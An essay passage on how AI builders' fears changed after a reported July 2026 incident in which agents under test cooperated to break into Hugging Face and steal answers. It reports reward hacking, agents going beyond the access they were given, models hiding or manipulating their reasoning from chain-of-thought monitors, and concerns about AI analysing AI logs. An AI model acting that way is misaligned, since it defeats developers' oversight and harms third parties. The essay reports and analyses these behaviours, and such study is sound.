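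Amodei writes that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. Meta has also reported one, according to *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* in The Indian Express.

### How the same methods can lead to new dangers

There is good reason to expect future AI to have a lot in common with present AI. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, attributes progress mainly to computing power. He regards new algorithms largely as discoveries developers make along the way as they use bigger computers. If he is right, the next models will come from much the same process as the current ones.

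Some failures have also persisted across generations. One is reward hacking, which means getting a reward in a way the developers didn't intend. OpenAI illustrates it with an agent from about ten years ago that was supposed to win a boat race but kept circling to collect the same targets and never finished. The agents in July were also pursuing a score, but the consequences were much more serious.

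Steady progress can make this sort of difference suddenly. Suppose an attack has ten steps and fails if any one of them fails. A model that completes each step 80% of the time completes the attack about 11% of the time. At 90% per step it succeeds about 35% of the time, and at 98% about 82%. A chart of the model's success rate on single steps would show only a modest rise.

Cooperation among agents can produce an even larger jump. Suppose an attack depends on five discoveries, and each agent has a 5% chance of making each one. An agent working alone makes all five about once in 3.2 million attempts. If 1,200 agents search independently and share what they find, they are almost certain to have all five. An engineer could test single agents for years without seeing anything that would prepare her for what the group could do.

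In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) lists five things she got wrong before she investigated the incident. She had assumed, for instance, that a few agents had escaped separately to steal the answers. She did not expect agents to risk failing their own tasks to collect information for the others. Six months earlier, the typical publicly known case of cheating was a single agent editing a test or opening an answer file.

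AI may also change faster as it takes over more of AI research. Amodei thinks progress has been drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly for this reason, and Pachocki expects the next few years to bring jumps at least as large as those since 2023. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI ran more experiments per researcher in mid-August than at any time since it began counting in January 2025. But more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours still needed human help at least once, and researchers handed very little high-level planning over to the agents. If AI takes over most of the research, builders will have less time to get to know each model before the next one replaces it.

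### Using a model without understanding it

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Amodei wrote that when a model summarizes a financial document, nobody knows precisely why it chooses one word over another. He called this lack of understanding essentially unprecedented in the history of technology.

Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside a model. This is difficult partly because most of a model's artificial neurons respond to several unrelated concepts. Researchers can use a mathematical technique to find combinations of neurons that each correspond to one concept, such as hedging or hesitating. Anthropic found more than 30 million of these combinations in a medium-sized model. But Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more, in which case Anthropic had found at most about 3% of them.

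Researchers have also traced a few chains of reasoning inside a model. When someone asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the concept of Dallas activates Texas, and Texas together with "capital" activates Austin. In a separate test, one team at Anthropic deliberately gave a model a flaw, and several other teams found it, some with interpretability tools.

Amodei bet that within five to ten years the field would be able to reliably diagnose problems in even very advanced AI, and Anthropic aimed to detect most problems by 2027. He also thought powerful AI might arrive as early as 2026 or 2027. In September 2026 he still said developers needed more time for interpretability, among other things, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Pachocki wrote that same month that researchers can discover how small mechanisms inside a model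 work but cannot fully describe what the whole model does.

OpenAI relies more on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works on a problem. The company tries not to reward or punish what a model writes there, so that training doesn't directly teach the model to hide anything. Pachocki reports that this method is becoming less reliable. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and developers have to supervise those messages. Models have also become better at manipulating their own reasoning, and can do more without writing any of it down.

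Even the investigators of the July incident had to learn much of what they know about it secondhand. They had too many records to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part, to analyze them. Hjalmar Wijk told The Indian Express that the AI analysis was "very credulous" about the agents' reasoning. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that the investigators noticed no lies in the analysis but were not confident they would have caught one.

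Builders are therefore familiar with using present systems, as the reply assumes, but they only partly understand them. This makes it less surprising that daily work hasn't calmed them. It also weakens the reply's contrast between present and future systems, because builders who fear the unknown have some reason to fear present systems too.

### Builders who grew more worried

Hinton is the best-known example of someone whose work on AI made him more afraid of it. When he left Google in May 2023, he told The New York Times that he no longer thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more. One of his reasons was that many copies of a model can learn different things and then share it all almost immediately, while people teach each other slowly. The models of 2023 already had this advantage, and he expected future ones to keep it.

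Pachocki had a similar experience at OpenAI the same year. After results first made him confident that his team could scale up the training of reasoning models, he and a colleague spent the night at the office, trying to take in that they would see machines meaningfully smarter than themselves in their lifetimes.

Amodei's writing shows a more gradual change. In April 2025 he wrote that nobody had seen solid evidence of deception and power-seeking by AI in truly real-world conditions. He could sympathize with people who found the theoretical arguments compelling and with those who found them laughable. By January 2026 he thought the world was "considerably closer to real danger" than in 2023, although he still disliked the exaggerated language of some warnings (SiliconANGLE, 2026). In September he said that companies must improve their models more slowly because AI had begun to speed up its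 own development and because of the July incident.

Each of these men fears future systems partly because of something he learned from present ones, so the future-systems reply fits them poorly. It would fit someone who found present models entirely reassuring and worried about superintelligence for separate reasons.

Alberto mentions in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that some readers saw the September essay as marketing, though he chose to take the worries at face value.

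People who call for slowing AI down also haven't necessarily raised their estimate of the chance of catastrophe. In November, Amodei (2026) rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he argues that the risk depends heavily on what builders and governments do, and that the right choices can make it very small. The essay proposes laws, including speed limits on AI improving itself. Someone could support these laws because they had become more afraid, or because they now saw a better way to reduce a risk they had always thought was large.

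### Informed people who are calmer

Yann LeCun, who thinks the risk of an existential catastrophe is effectively zero, expects future AI to be very different from today's. He has argued for years that language models lack lasting memory, the ability to plan and a proper understanding of the physical world, and that AI smarter than people will therefore need a new design. He has compared trying to control such AI now to trying to make jet airliners safe in 1925, before anyone had invented the turbojet. Engineers made jets safe while developing them, and he expects the same to happen with AI.

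LeCun may be right that language models won't reach human-level intelligence, but Pachocki points out that AI can be very dangerous without matching people at everything if it surpasses them at enough things. In July, models of the kind LeCun considers a dead end broke into a company. LeCun's argument also makes it hard to be sure of a risk estimate near zero, because nobody can know how difficult future AI will be to control if nobody knows its design.

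Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University are calmer for nearly the opposite reason. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they expect AI to change the world over decades, as electricity did, because organizations adopt new technology slowly. They also argue that nobody would give a system power over important decisions until it proved reliable in less critical work, and that a badly flawed system would fail those earlier tests. On this view, people become familiar with AI gradually, which helps keep them safe.

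The July incident is a problem for this argument because the agents gained access to Hugging Face during a test, though nobody had given it to them. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that OpenAI ran the test with weak safeguards, and that ordinary engineering would have prevented most of the trouble. The hundredfold difference that OpenAI measured supports them. But their argument also depends on developers noticing failures and acting on them, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs. In late May, one of the company's teams saw agents posting messages and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July didn't know how significant this was.

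The table shows that people can be calm or worried whichever way they see the gap.

| | Future AI as a break from present systems | Future AI as a continuation of present systems |
|---|---|---|
| Calmer | LeCun: developers will make it safe when they know its design | Narayanan and Kapoor: people will test it gradually and adapt |
| More worried | Amodei on 2023: the dangers were real, but the models were too simple to study them on | Amodei in 2026: present models already show what could go wrong |

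Whether builders' fears of future AI are justified depends both on how similar it will be to present systems and on what builders have seen in those systems.

### A small accident as a warning

Slovic's 1987 article describes an accident's signal potential, the degree to which people take it as a sign of worse to come, and this idea is useful for judging how people reacted to the July incident. A train crash can kill many people and cause little alarm beyond their families and friends, because everyone knows roughly how trains work and why they crash. A small accident at a nuclear reactor can have enormous effects if people see it as such a sign. Slovic found that signal potential was greater for hazards that people rated high on both dread and unknown risk.

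His main example was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania in 1979. It killed nobody at the time, and few if any later cancer deaths were expected. But it led to stricter regulation, more opposition to nuclear power and large costs for the whole industry.

The July incident fits this description well, and OpenAI itself calls it a "warning shot". Nobody was hurt, and Amodei considers the economic damage minimal. But he worries that within six to twelve months a similar group of agents could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. To Cotra, the incident feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" compared with the cheating of six months earlier, though this is an impression of how far AI has come, not an estimate of the chance of takeover.

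In response, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful results, on its latest models intended for release. It also moved staff to security and safety work, and in late August it was still delaying its largest planned training run while it tested its safeguards. Suhas Subramanyam, a member of the US Congress, told The Indian Express that companies should have to report such incidents.

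Slovic was writing mainly about the public, whereas many of the people who took this incident as a warning build or study AI for a living. They know much more about the technology than most people knew about reactors in 1979. But they understand it less well than engineers understand trains, so they have good reason to pay attention to small accidents. An engineer usually learns little about trains in general from another crash, while an accident in a system that nobody fully understands can reveal a way of failing that nobody had considered, as it did for Cotra.

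High signal potential therefore explains why people's reaction was so much larger than the damage. It doesn't show that they overreacted, because the accident may really have been a sign of worse to come.

### Bias or reasonable updating

Alberto says the year's incidents can be read either as evidence of a technology that its developers can't control or as "good old-fashioned industry-wide negligence". His argument about politics doesn't depend on which reading is correct, but the choice greatly affects how far an incident should change a catastrophe estimate.

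Suppose an engineer gives a 10% chance that future AI will be disastrous. She thinks an incident like July's had a 60% chance of happening by now if it will be, and a 20% chance if it won't. Her estimate should then rise to 25%:

(10% × 60%) / (10% × 60% + 90% × 20%) = 25%

A colleague who also starts at 10% blames careless testing, which could easily have caused an incident either way. He puts the two chances at 60% and 50%, so his estimate should rise only to about 12%. Both are responding reasonably to the same event, and they disagree because they explain it differently. Surprise also matters, because someone who fully expected the incident has no reason to change her mind. One commenter on Cotra's post, who had used language models a lot but didn't know the technical details, was not surprised by it.

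Research into the causes could show whether the engineer or her colleague is closer to the truth. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to be able to run the models themselves, reproduce the behaviour in similar situations and search the training data. Removing parts of that data and checking whether the behaviour changes would also help. If the behaviour disappeared once developers took out the impossible tasks and restored the usual safeguards, the engineer should move most of the way back towards 10%. If it kept returning in new forms, her colleague should become more worried.

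Builders who follow the evidence should also respond to good news. If no incident like July's had happened, the engineer's estimate should have fallen from 10% to about 5%. The absence of such attacks in 2023 was no reason for her to grow calmer, because models then were too weak to mount one, whatever future AI turns out to be like. Models can now do it, so a quiet year should reassure her if companies monitor well enough to catch an incident. If she raised her estimate after July but wouldn't lower it after several such years, dread would be a more likely explanation.

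Pachocki says GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest model, is significantly better aligned with what people intend than GPT-5.6 Sol. He still calls for extreme caution, because he doubts that progress in alignment will keep up with the models' growing intelligence. His caution could reflect a sound judgement about which is advancing faster, or a refusal to be reassured by good news. It would be easier to tell if he said in advance what result would persuade him that it was safe to speed up again.

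An experiment could test the role of dread more directly. Researchers could give two groups of builders the same technical facts about the July incident, and also show one group the agents' most striking messages about the "swarm" and the "collective". These messages would need to add no information about what the agents did or why. If the builders who read them gave higher catastrophe estimates, the difference would be due to how the incident was described.
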